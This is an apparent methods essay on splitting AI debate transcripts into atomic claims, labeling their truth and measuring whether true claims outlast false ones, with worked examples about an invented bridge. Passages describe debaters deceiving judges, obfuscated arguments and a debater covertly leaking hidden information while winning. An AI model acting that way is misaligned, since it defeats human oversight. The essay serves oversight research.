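# Extracting and Truth-Labeling Atomic Claims in Debate Transcripts

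## Claims, truth and survival in a debate

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question and criticize each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that these criticisms will let a judge who could not have answered the question alone tell which side is right.

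Researchers usually score such debates by how often the judge picks the correct answer. A finer method splits the transcript into atomic claims, which are short statements that each assert one thing and that a reader can check and understand without the rest of the transcript. An annotator labels each claim true or false and records whether it survived the debate, as defined by a stated rule. With enough debates, researchers can test whether true claims survive more often than false ones, which judge accuracy doesn't measure.

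### The game and the hope behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads everything and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. Irving et al. suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

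"AI safety via debate" uses a choice of holiday as its running example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, and does not need to survey every argument for every destination. The judge only needs to assess the point at which the two agents can no longer answer each other.

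All of this depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They leave its truth in any given setting as an empirical question. They illustrate the intuition with a game they played informally, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But if it were grass, there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. The intuition is that lying is harder because the lie must fit everything the opponent can point to, and a single inconsistency is enough to refute it.

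That intuition can be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that we could infer honesty from success at debate only if training brought the models close to the game's equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy, and if honesty were the best strategy there. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computation available. A false claim inside such an argument survives because neither debater can show what is wrong with it.

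### What judge accuracy measures

To test whether judges reach the truth, experimenters usually change the original game by assigning answers to the debaters instead of letting them choose. One debater must defend the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. A debater's assigned answer is their position. The literature often calls the debater with the correct position the honest side and the opponent the dishonest side. These names are a little misleading because they describe only the positions, and either side may make true or false claims during the debate.

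*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which human debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short excerpts they chose to quote. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is correct half of the time.

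Newer work also uses the answer as the unit of evaluation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance (p = .068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a better reward label for a stronger model's answer.

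These figures help show whether debate is useful for supervision, but they don't directly measure how individual statements fared. In some designs this is deliberate. In the mathematics debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step should therefore win.

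### The right side can say false things

Michael and colleagues published transcripts in which this happens. In one, about the story "Jupiter's Joke", the debater defending the correct answer claimed that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted the passage in which a patrol picks them up on Mars, and the first debater admitted having read the story too quickly. By then the judge thought the first debater had told two flat lies, called that reason enough to vote against them, and gave the wrong answer a 90% probability.

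The debate ended in the wrong verdict. It worked as its inventors hoped on the location of the emeralds, where a true claim prevailed over a false one. But the side with the correct answer had made the false claim, and the emeralds' location had little to do with the question.

In another of their debates, the debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended 99% confident in the wrong answer.

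Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the human debates that judges got wrong. In 8% of these, the honest debater, who argues for the correct position, had said something false and been caught. Judges got about 25 of the 154 human debates wrong, so 8% is roughly two debates, which is too few to support a rate. If the honest debater said something false, was not caught and won, the debate counted as a success and was not tagged. Judge accuracy cannot detect such cases, and they may well be more common.

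### The wrong side can argue from true things

The opposite case was there from the start. Irving and colleagues tested their idea on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. Two agents see the digit and commit to rival labels, then take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees nothing else. The agents cannot falsify a pixel. The lying agent can only choose which true pixels to show. With six pixels the agent with the correct label won on 88.9% of images, a large improvement on the 59.4% that the judge scored with randomly chosen pixels. On the remaining 11.1% a false position won, and every piece of evidence in those games was true. (The successful lies clustered: it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.)

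Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built something similar in prose in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two debaters argue over who committed the crime in a short detective story. One accuses the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both are told to stick to the facts of the story and dispute only what those facts mean. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, extra length, fallacious reasoning or an early anchoring suggestion, while keeping the pool of facts the same. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. This figure probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary rhetorical change, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

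Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make a more abstract version of this point in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Many strategies will generally give a debater an acceptable chance of winning, and they differ in which correct claims the debater presents, in what order and with what framing. A debater can therefore choose among them for some other purpose without giving up that chance. In their mathematical model of debate, small biases in the debater's reports leave the outcome unchanged, while the information leaked about an unrelated hidden question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove this for an idealised protocol and do not test it on language models. The elementary point that carries over is that the same verdict is compatible with many different transcripts, so knowing the verdict cannot replace examining the transcript.

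### An invented debate about a bridge

A small example makes the bookkeeping easier to follow. It is invented, bridge and all.

An annotator checks claims against a text called the reference. According to the reference, a bridge closed in March 2019 after inspectors found cracked bearings, the river flooded in June 2019, and repairs cost £2.1 million. The debate question is whether the flood closed the bridge.

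Debater A has the correct position, "no", and argues, "The bridge closed in March 2019, three months before the flood, and repairs cost £3 million." Debater B has the wrong position, "yes", and argues, "The river flooded in 2019, and inspectors found cracked bearings, which floods often cause."

A's dates settle the question. A's cost figure is wrong and also irrelevant. B makes two true claims and one undecidable claim, meaning that the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. B also misleads by suggesting, without quite asserting, that the flood cracked the bearings, when inspectors had found the cracks months before the water rose.

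Now suppose the judge rules for A. The judge explains that the flood cannot have closed the bridge, which closed in March 2019, three months before that year's flood, and that A was also right that the repairs cost £3 million. In this example, a claim survives if the judge accepts it in the explanation, though other rules are possible. The procedure is meant to produce a table like this one.

| Claim | Speaker | Truth label | Survived |
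|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2019. | A | true | yes |
| The bridge closed three months before the flood. | A | true | yes |
| Repairs to the bridge cost £3 million. | A | false | yes |
| The river flooded in 2019. | B | true | yes |
| Inspectors found cracked bearings in the bridge. | B | true | no |
| Floods often cause cracked bearings in bridges. | B | undecidable | no |

The two positions have no rows of their own. "The flood closed the bridge" is a false statement like any other, but whether the judge accepts it is the verdict. Giving it a row would mix judge accuracy into a measure meant to be separate from it.

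### The truth-survival difference

The quantity to estimate from such a table is the survival rate of true claims minus the survival rate of false claims:

D = (true claims that survived ÷ all true claims) − (false claims that survived ÷ all false claims)

D runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means true claims survive more often than false ones, zero means survival is unrelated to truth, and a negative value means false claims survive more often. Both fractions exclude undecidable claims.

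In the bridge debate, three of the four true claims survived and so did the only false one, so D is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The judge got the answer right even though false claims survived at a higher rate than true ones. If the judge had rejected the wrong cost figure, D would have been 0.75, a full point higher because of one claim. D is therefore informative only when it pools claims from many debates.

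Suppose a hundred debates yield 200 true claims, of which 150 survive, and 50 false ones, of which 20 survive. D is then 75% minus 40%, or 35 percentage points. The share of surviving claims that are true is 88% (150 of 170), but this figure partly reflects the starting mix, since 80% of the claims were true before anyone challenged them. If the debates had done no sorting and false claims had also survived at 75%, the survivors would still have been 80% true. D accounts for the starting mix by comparing the number of surviving claims of each kind with the number of that kind at the start.

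This difference is also closer than judge accuracy to the proposition that Irving and colleagues started from, since a debater refutes a statement, not an assigned side. The match is imperfect because a lie involves intent, and a truth label records only whether a claim matches the reference, not why the debater made it. The debater who misplaced the emeralds, for example, had only misread a story.

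Judges may already be relying on D without measuring it. Michael and colleagues noticed that single consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, about 402 characters against 362. They suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so the speaker needs less quotation to support it. A judge who reasons that way assumes that false claims are refuted more often than true ones. If D, with survival defined as going unrefuted, is near zero, that assumption is wrong, and a respectable accuracy score could hide the mistake for a long time. All of this presumes that the labels are right, and wrong labels can shrink the difference, create one or reverse its sign.

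## Splitting a debate transcript into checkable claims

In the bridge debate, one sentence from Debater A becomes three claims. To split it, an annotator or a program has to decide where the sentence divides, what "repairs" refers to, and whether to include claims the debater only hinted at. A mistake at this stage can attribute a false claim to a debater who never made it. Careful labeling will not catch the mistake, because the label will be correct for the claim as written.

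The procedure has seven steps:

1. Segment the transcript into turns, and each turn into sentences.
2. Select the content that a reader could check, leaving out opinions, advice and appeals to the judge.
3. Resolve ambiguity by working out what each pronoun or loose phrase refers to.
4. Decompose each sentence into atomic claims.
5. Decontextualize each claim, which means rewriting it so that it keeps its meaning outside the transcript.
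6. Attach the speaker and the turn.
7. Merge restatements, so that a repeated claim has one row and a list of its mentions.

Most methods for splitting text into checkable claims come from fact-checking, where the source is usually a politician's speech, a social media post or a chatbot's answer.

### From picking sentences to writing claims

Early automated fact-checking concentrated on selecting which claims to check, and much of it used political debates. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) presents the ClaimBuster dataset of 23,533 sentences from all US general-election presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Over two years, 101 trained coders sorted the sentences into three classes, which *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) explains. A sentence is check-worthy if it makes a factual claim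 whose truth the public would want to know, an "unimportant factual sentence" if it states a fact that isn't worth checking, and "non-factual" if it is subjective, like an opinion.

CheckThat! turned the task into a regular competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data. According to the survey *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021), finding check-worthy claims had been a main task there every year since 2018. The data soon included more than debates. One of the English collections for 2020 consisted of 962 Twitter posts about COVID-19. *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (2025) reports that by 2025 CheckThat! was also running a task on claim normalization in 20 languages. In claim normalization, systems rewrite a text, often a social media post, to remove redundancy and ambiguity and leave only its central assertion.

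Check-worthiness is the wrong filter for measuring D, the survival rate of true claims minus that of false ones. The only false claim in the debate is A's repair cost, and a coder might well drop it as unimportant because it has no bearing on why the bridge closed.

*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) illustrates a subtler problem. Its dataset covers four debates from the 2016 US election, 5,415 sentences in all, and records which sentences each of nine fact-checking outlets examined. The journalists considered context when choosing sentences, and their choices included claims that the candidates had disputed heavily during the debate. That is sensible for a newspaper, but if a claim counts as surviving when it goes unrefuted, a sample chosen this way contains too many claims that were likely to fail.

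The alternative is to keep every claim that evidence could settle, even if no one cares about it. Metropolitansky and Larson take this approach in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) because they consider check-worthiness subjective. Checkability is open to disagreement too. *WildClaims* (2025) ran two automatic extractors on the same conversations between people and a chatbot. One found at least one factual claim in 79.0% of the conversations and the other in 45.1%.

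### How Claimify extracts a claim

Claimify, an extractor by Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research, shows the middle steps of the procedure in detail. It takes a question and a written answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence to a large language model with some of the surrounding sentences.

In the selection stage, the model determines whether the sentence contains anything checkable. If only part of the sentence is checkable, the model rewrites it to keep that part. For example, it reduces "The partnership between John and Jane illustrates the importance of collaboration" to the claim that John and Jane have a partnership. Claimify runs this stage three times and keeps the sentence if at least two runs find checkable content.

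Claimify's disambiguation stage handles two kinds of ambiguity. The first is unclear reference. In "They will update the policy next year", it is unclear who "they" are, which policy is meant, and which year "next year" is. The second is grammar that allows two readings. If AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have advanced in both fields or in only one. The model judges whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of the sentence are clear.

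Sentences that pass go to the decomposition stage, where the model splits them into standalone claims. It usually puts wording inferred from context in square brackets so that readers can tell it apart from the source's own wording.

Microsoft's blog post *Claimify* gives an example of a sentence discarded for ambiguity. The sentence reports a U.N. finding that contaminated water in Derna, Libya, had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". The quoted phrase could be the U.N.'s view or the writer's own comment. Because the model predicted that readers would not agree on which was meant, Claimify discarded the whole sentence, including the clear finding about illness.

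This caution excluded few usable sentences from Metropolitansky and Larson's data. They removed 9% of sentences before one of their tests, but 8% were unusable anyway (fragments, headings, bare references), so refusals account for only about 1%. The share could be much higher in a debate, because a debater may gain more from ambiguity than a chatbot answering a question does. An opponent cannot easily refute a sentence with two readings. It would be safer to discard only the ambiguous clause, and to log each refusal with its speaker and turn in case refusals fall mostly on one side.

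### What the Claimify tests measured

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the system on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote to a wide range of questions. They compared it with three other extractors, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. DnD comes from *DnDScore* (2024) and uses a single prompt to decompose and decontextualize. All four extractors used GPT-4o, so the differences in their results come from the methods and not the underlying model.

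They judged the claims on three properties. Entailment means that if the source is true, the claim must be true. Coverage means that the claims include all the checkable content and leave out the rest. To measure it, they used a model to break each sentence into small pieces of information and check whether each piece appeared in the claims. They count a claim as decontextualized if any context it leaves out would not change the result of fact-checking it.

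| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Checkable pieces captured | Uncheckable pieces kept out | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

(The last column uses Google search for evidence. With Bing the figures were similar.)

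Entailment alone can make an extractor look better than it is. VeriScore matched Claimify on entailment but missed nearly half of the checkable content. DnD captured the most checkable content but also extracted about four-fifths of the uncheckable material. Claimify's balance looks the most useful of the four for estimating D, though it missed about an eighth of the checkable content.

The 99% may be slightly too high. GPT-4o also judged entailment, and when the researchers labeled 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with it on five. In three of those, GPT-4o had accepted a claim that did not follow from the source. The sample is small and covers four methods, but three missed errors in 80 is a higher rate than the 1% of failures reported for Claimify.

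### Too little context, or too much

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that the usual test for decontextualization, asking a reader whether the claim makes sense alone, is unreliable. "John Smith supports government regulations" passes this test. But if Smith said so on a podcast about electric vehicles, a fact-checker could find that he opposes regulation of AI and healthcare and mark the claim false, although that opposition doesn't contradict the original sentence. Conversely, "the court" in a sentence about the Florida recount and George W. Bush's presidency looks incomplete but does no harm, because only one court fits.

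They therefore compare verdicts on a short and a long version of each claim. A model writes the long version by adding as much of the original context as possible. A search then gathers evidence for each version separately, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. Even for Claimify, which scored best, the two versions received different verdicts in 11.5% of cases with Google and 12.5% with Bing. Some of these differences probably come from the searches returning different pages, which a debate with one fixed reference would avoid.

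Adding too much context can also make a claim harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of a sentence about "she", who won an athletics medal in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" could still lead a checker to the wrong person, so the claim should specify which Ann Jansson. But if the rewrite also gives her date of birth and her club, a document that confirms the medal but omits her birthday no longer supports the claim.

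Their solution has two conditions. The rewritten claim must have the same truth conditions alone as the original had in context. Among the rewrites that meet this condition, the best is the one that the most documents support:

m* = the m for which |E(m)| is largest

where m is a candidate rewrite and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support it. In practice nobody counts the documents. A model looks for ambiguity in the claim's main subject, picks a distinguishing detail such as profession or location, and adds only that. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this relies on what the model already knows about the subject instead of on the source, which can introduce errors.

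Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often added context changes a claim from supported to unsupported. They decontextualized claims from ChatGPT answers and looked for rewrites that contained more than one fact. For each of these, a model wrote an article supporting every fact in the answer except one that the rewrite had added. With a loosely worded rewriting prompt, the addition changed the label of 13.4% of all claims, compared with 3.9% for a stricter prompt. The researchers inspected these cases and judged that 72.5% of those from the loose prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one did contain too much, which lowers the rates to about 10% and 2%.

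In a debate, the context added to a claim may itself be false. Suppose an extractor rewrites A's first claim as "The bridge, which cost £3 million to repair, closed in March 2019." A's date is right, but a checker would have to mark the whole sentence false because the repair cost is wrong. An extractor should take context from the debate question or from undisputed descriptions, never from another claim that still needs a label.

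### The bridge debate, extracted in full

Segmentation is easy here because A and B each have one turn of one sentence. Both sentences are entirely checkable, so selection removes nothing. The remaining steps fill in what the speakers left unsaid and split the sentences into claims.

| Speaker and turn | Words spoken | Supplied from context | Atomic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | "The bridge closed in March 2019" | nothing | The bridge closed in March 2019. |
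| A, 1 | "three months before the flood" | what closed | The bridge closed three months before the flood. |
| A, 1 | "repairs cost £3 million" | repairs to what | Repairs to the bridge cost £3 million. |
| B, 2 | "The river flooded in 2019" | nothing | The river flooded in 2019. |
| B, 2 | "inspectors found cracked bearings" | where | Inspectors found cracked bearings in the bridge. |
| B, 2 | "which floods often cause" | what "which" refers to | Floods often cause cracked bearings in bridges. |

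"The bridge" and "the flood" need no further description because, as with "the court", the reference describes only one of each. "Often" can stay because it is vague rather than ambiguous, and Claimify's instructions distinguish the two. A's phrase "the flood" presupposes that a flood happened, but that claim gets no row of its own because the debate question already stated it.

An extractor could keep dividing the claims. A's second claim contains an order of events and a three-month gap, and either could be wrong without the other. Metropolitansky and Larson note that the search for the smallest unit has no clear end. For example, splitting the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags eventually yields "California exists". Each research team has to set a stopping rule and apply it equally to both debaters, since the rule affects every count made from the table.

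B said that inspectors found cracked bearings and that floods often cause such cracks. An extractor might mistakenly combine the two into "The flood cracked the bridge's bearings" and record this instead of the general claim about floods. The judge did not accept the new claim, and it is false because the inspectors had found the cracks before the flood.

With the correct extraction, D was −0.25. With the bad extraction, one of the two false claims survived, so D is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. The sign has flipped even though every label is correct for its claim.

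The mistake is tempting because B plainly wanted the judge to draw that conclusion. Recording only explicit assertions leaves insinuations unchecked, but the table would depend on the annotator's interpretation if it included implied claims. Listing implied claims separately and excluding them from the main estimate would at least keep them distinct from what the debater asserted.

### What a debate adds to ordinary prose

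Suppose A opens the second round of the bridge debate with "My opponent says the flood closed the bridge." If the extractor drops the first three words, the table attributes to A the statement A is attacking. Extractors make this kind of error. In Microsoft's example about the water in Derna, a simple prompt turned the U.N.'s finding into an unattributed statement that the water had caused illness.

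Claimify's instructions guard against this by telling the model to keep the attribution whenever a sentence reports what someone said or did. In a transcript, this rule must apply only to speech reported within a turn, not to the turn's own speaker. "Debater A says that repairs cost £3 million" is true however much they cost, so keeping every attribution would turn false statements into true claims. The speaker's name therefore belongs in the speaker column. If Debater A says "Debater B said that the flood closed the bridge", the claim keeps the attribution to Debater B, and a checker needs to test it against the transcript, not the reference about the bridge.

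Quotations need similar care. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted from a story that the judge could not see. Such a quotation can support two claims. One is that the story contains the quoted words, which a program can check by matching text. The other is that the words are true within the story, which they may not be if the character speaking them is lying.

Debaters also mention claims without asserting them, and sometimes make assertions that are easy to miss. Suppose A argues, "Even if the flood had damaged the deck, the bridge was already shut." A asserts that the bridge was already shut, but not that the flood damaged the deck. B answers, "Fine, it closed in March, but the flood kept it closed." B's concession asserts the closing date. It is a true claim from the dishonest side, and it also repeats A's claim. An extractor that treats it only as B repeating A's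 view will undercount what B got right.

Claim extraction tends to drop rhetorical questions. Metropolitansky and Larson treated questions as unusable, which is reasonable when a chatbot ends its answer with "What do you think?" But when A asks, "How could a June flood close a bridge that shut in March?", A wants the judge to believe both dates. An annotator can rewrite the question as the statement it implies, then decompose that statement as usual.

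Hedges are harder to handle. "Repairs probably cost about £3 million" is wrong if the true figure is £2.1 million, unless "about" allows a very wide margin. Removing both hedges makes the claim stronger than anything A said, but keeping "probably" turns it into a report of A's confidence, which the reference can hardly contradict. Claimify's selection stage tends to discard speculative sentences, which would let a debater keep falsehoods out of the table by adding "might". One compromise is to keep "about" in the claim and record "probably" in a separate column, so that researchers can calculate D with and without hedged claims.

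Other errors come from separating things that are true only together. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence calling cars and trucks the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. Splitting it produces the claims that cars are the largest source and that trucks are, neither of which the sentence supports. Splitting can also break comparisons such as "three months before the flood", which need both events, and it can lose causes. A simple prompt reduced a sentence saying that inflation had driven down Argentina's currency to the claim that the currency had plunged, which can be true even if inflation had nothing to do with it.

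The step from premises to conclusion is the hardest part to keep. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, one extractor split a sentence about gene therapy into six claims, covering the therapy's aims, the genes it delivers and the cells it targets. All six leave out the sentence's main point, that gene therapy treats disease by delivering those genes to those cells. In a debate, the link between the pieces may be the only thing in dispute, and Liu and colleagues designed their detective debates this way. If the debaters kept to the facts as instructed, their claims about the case would all be true, and D would be undefined because there would be no false claims. An annotator can write an inference down as a separate claim ("cracked bearings show that a flood damaged the bridge"), but many references will neither support nor contradict it.

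A claim may be spread over several turns. If A asks when the bridge closed and B says "March", neither turn alone contains the claim that the bridge closed in March. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), which looks at where fact-checking systems fail on spoken dialogue, recommends joining adjacent turns into one standalone claim and giving the system information about the speakers' roles.

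Two existing prompts show how that information helps make a remark understandable on its own. The fact-checking prototype in *KI4Demokratie* (2025) gives the model the date, the speaker and the speaker's party, so it can rewrite a remark by Christian Lindner of Germany's FDP about the bad mood "among all other parties" as a claim about all parties except the FDP. In a debate, phrases like "the other side" and "my first point" need to be replaced in the same way. *CIG* (2026) has a prompt for conversations among several people, and its output includes the speaker, the person addressed and the turn. In its example, one person hopes their children will own guns. The other two remarks make sense only in light of that one, because one person thinks "the opposite" and another cites statistics on how "that" adds to the risk of suicide.

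*CIG* also prompts the model not to output paraphrases of the same claim. A debate study should merge paraphrases too, but keep a list of every mention, because each one gives the opponent another chance to reply. It should merge two statements only if neither could be true while the other is false. If A says in the second round that the bridge closed "before the flood", that claim is weaker than "three months before the flood", so it gets its own row.

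### A manual check of 410 claims

Extraction from ordinary answers can be very accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) split model answers into claims before estimating how reliable each claim was. Two of the authors checked the splitting by reading 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Three of the answers were biographies, and the rest were short collections of facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

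They found 409 of the 410 claims (99.8%) faithful to the answer. Thirteen of the faithful claims (3.2% of all 410) were impossible to understand on their own, and the extractor missed only three claims. If the claims were independent, one unfaithful claim in 410 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

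The texts were also very easy to process, because each answer had one author, who described one subject and had no opponent to quote, concede to or mislead. A pronoun in a biography nearly always refers to the biography's subject, but "it" in a debate may refer to something the other debater said a round earlier. Claimify's disambiguation stage, as tested, used only the five preceding sentences as context. Metropolitansky and Larson say they have tested Claimify only on long chatbot answers, and they list political speeches among the texts still to try.

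A debate study therefore needs its own manual check, with separate error rates for the two sides and for difficult constructions such as reported speech and hedged claims. A low overall error rate can still leave D uncertain, because false claims are usually the smaller group. In the earlier example of a hundred debates with 250 claims, 20 of the 50 false claims survived and D was 35 percentage points. Suppose the extractor adds five false claims that nobody made. Then 98% of the claims are still faithful, but D rises to 38.6 points if none of the five survives and falls to 29.5 if they all do.

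## Scores built from claim counts, and how splitting changes them

Researchers who study factual errors in chatbot answers have built several scores by splitting a text into claims and counting how many are true. A debate study will probably borrow their tools. These scores give the share of a text's claims that are true, whereas D compares how often true and false claims survive. The scores and D both depend on claim counts, so both can change when a different program splits the same text.

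### FActScore and its error rate

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, which are much the same as atomic claims. They then calculate the share that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = facts in y that the source supports ÷ all facts in y

Here y is one text, and researchers call the share f(y) its factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

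The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, which is why Min and colleagues used them. But the facts in a debate aren't equally important. In the bridge debate, A's irrelevant repair cost counts as much as the closing date. Min and colleagues also warn that the score may not suit human writing that contains deliberate deception, and a debater with the wrong position has a strong incentive to deceive.

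FActScore first reports scores computed by hand, using biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a model's draft splits, and a separate group labeled each fact. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. When two annotators labeled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. Splitting was useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

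Hand labeling cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to label each fact true or false. They report an error below two percentage points, which was impressive in 2023, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, using whichever variant worked best for each system. The variant with errors of 1.4 points on InstructGPT and 0.4 on ChatGPT was off by 9.9 on PerplexityAI.

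The total can also be nearly right when many labels are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. One baseline in the same experiment labels facts at random, which scores every system at 50%, yet it was off by only 7.5 points on InstructGPT and 8.3 on ChatGPT. Random labels would be useless for estimating D, because claims labeled true and claims labeled false would survive equally often on average.

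The labeler that judged single facts most accurately did not always give the most accurate total. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than the smaller model, but most of its mistakes were unsupported facts marked as supported, so they inflated the total instead of canceling out. Researchers studying survival should choose a labeler by its accuracy on individual claims, measured separately for true and false claims.

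### Recall, and how many facts are enough

A text can get perfect precision by including very little information. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It uses Google searches in place of a fixed source, and its score combines precision with a form of recall. If a text makes N claims and S of them are supported, then:

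P = S ÷ N

R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported facts a reader would want. With K set to 64, an answer with 32 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, so its F1@64 is about 62%.

F1@K depends heavily on the choice of K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the original experiments, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first at both K = 64 and K = 178, but its score fell from 95.0% to 66.4%.

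SAFE's counts also depend on where it looks for evidence. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money and found that the new counts correlated with the original method's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. It calls the effect very small, which is fair for ranking models. For estimating D, the lower correlation matters more because false claims are usually the smaller group.

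Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as checkable, which is unrealistic for most kinds of writing. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines each claim as describing a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore's claims are therefore often longer than FActScore's.

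Human evaluators found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of writing. This supports how VeriScore splits text into claims, but not its truth labels. In a later comparison, Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriScore missed nearly half of the checkable content. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one task does not necessarily correlate with its score on another, so a method's good record on biographies is weak evidence that it will work on debates.

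*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, running VeriScore with GPT-5 and setting K to the median number of supported claims across all models' answers in the same domain. Adding a model whose answers contain more supported claims can therefore change the other models' scores.

No value of K makes much sense for a debater. A needed only the closing date and the flood's date to win the argument about the bridge. If K were 10, A's two true claims out of three would give a recall of 20% and an F1@10 of about 31%, and A could raise the score by stating eight more true facts about the bridge. Reporting each side's precision alongside its number of claims would be more informative, much as Min and colleagues recommend for chatbots.

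### One sentence, four scores

In the bridge debate, A said, "The bridge closed in March 2019, three months before the flood, and repairs cost £3 million." Only the cost is wrong. The sentence's precision depends on how finely someone splits it into claims.

| Claims taken from A's sentence | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The closing with its date and timing; the cost | 1 of 2 | 50% |
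| The closing date; the gap before the flood; the cost | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The same three, plus "There was a bridge" and "The bridge closed" | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, notes that two models can split the same text into different numbers of claims and so produce different scores. He credits Wanner and colleagues (2024) with showing that fact-checking results depend on the splitting method.

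That sensitivity varies with the text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, scored the same biographies with FActScore's own splitting prompt and with the finer one that Wanner and colleagues designed. The two scores were almost identical on ordinary biographies (54.0% and 53.9%) but differed on biographies that a model had learned to fill with obvious statements (83.0% and 75.9%). This makes sense, because extra splits don't change precision when they multiply supported and unsupported claims at the same rate.

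D has a different weakness. Splitting changes it only if the new claims alter the survival rate among true claims or among false ones. In the earlier example of a hundred debates, 150 of 200 true claims and 20 of 50 false claims survived. The table shows the effect of three changes in splitting, assuming that all parts of a divided claim survive or fail together.

| Change in splitting | Share of claims that are true | D, in percentage points |
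|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 35.0 |
| Each true claim becomes two true claims | 88.9% | 35.0 |
| Each false claim becomes one true and one false claim | 83.3% | 28.0 |
| The splitter adds 100 trivial true claims, all of which survive | 85.7% | 43.3 |

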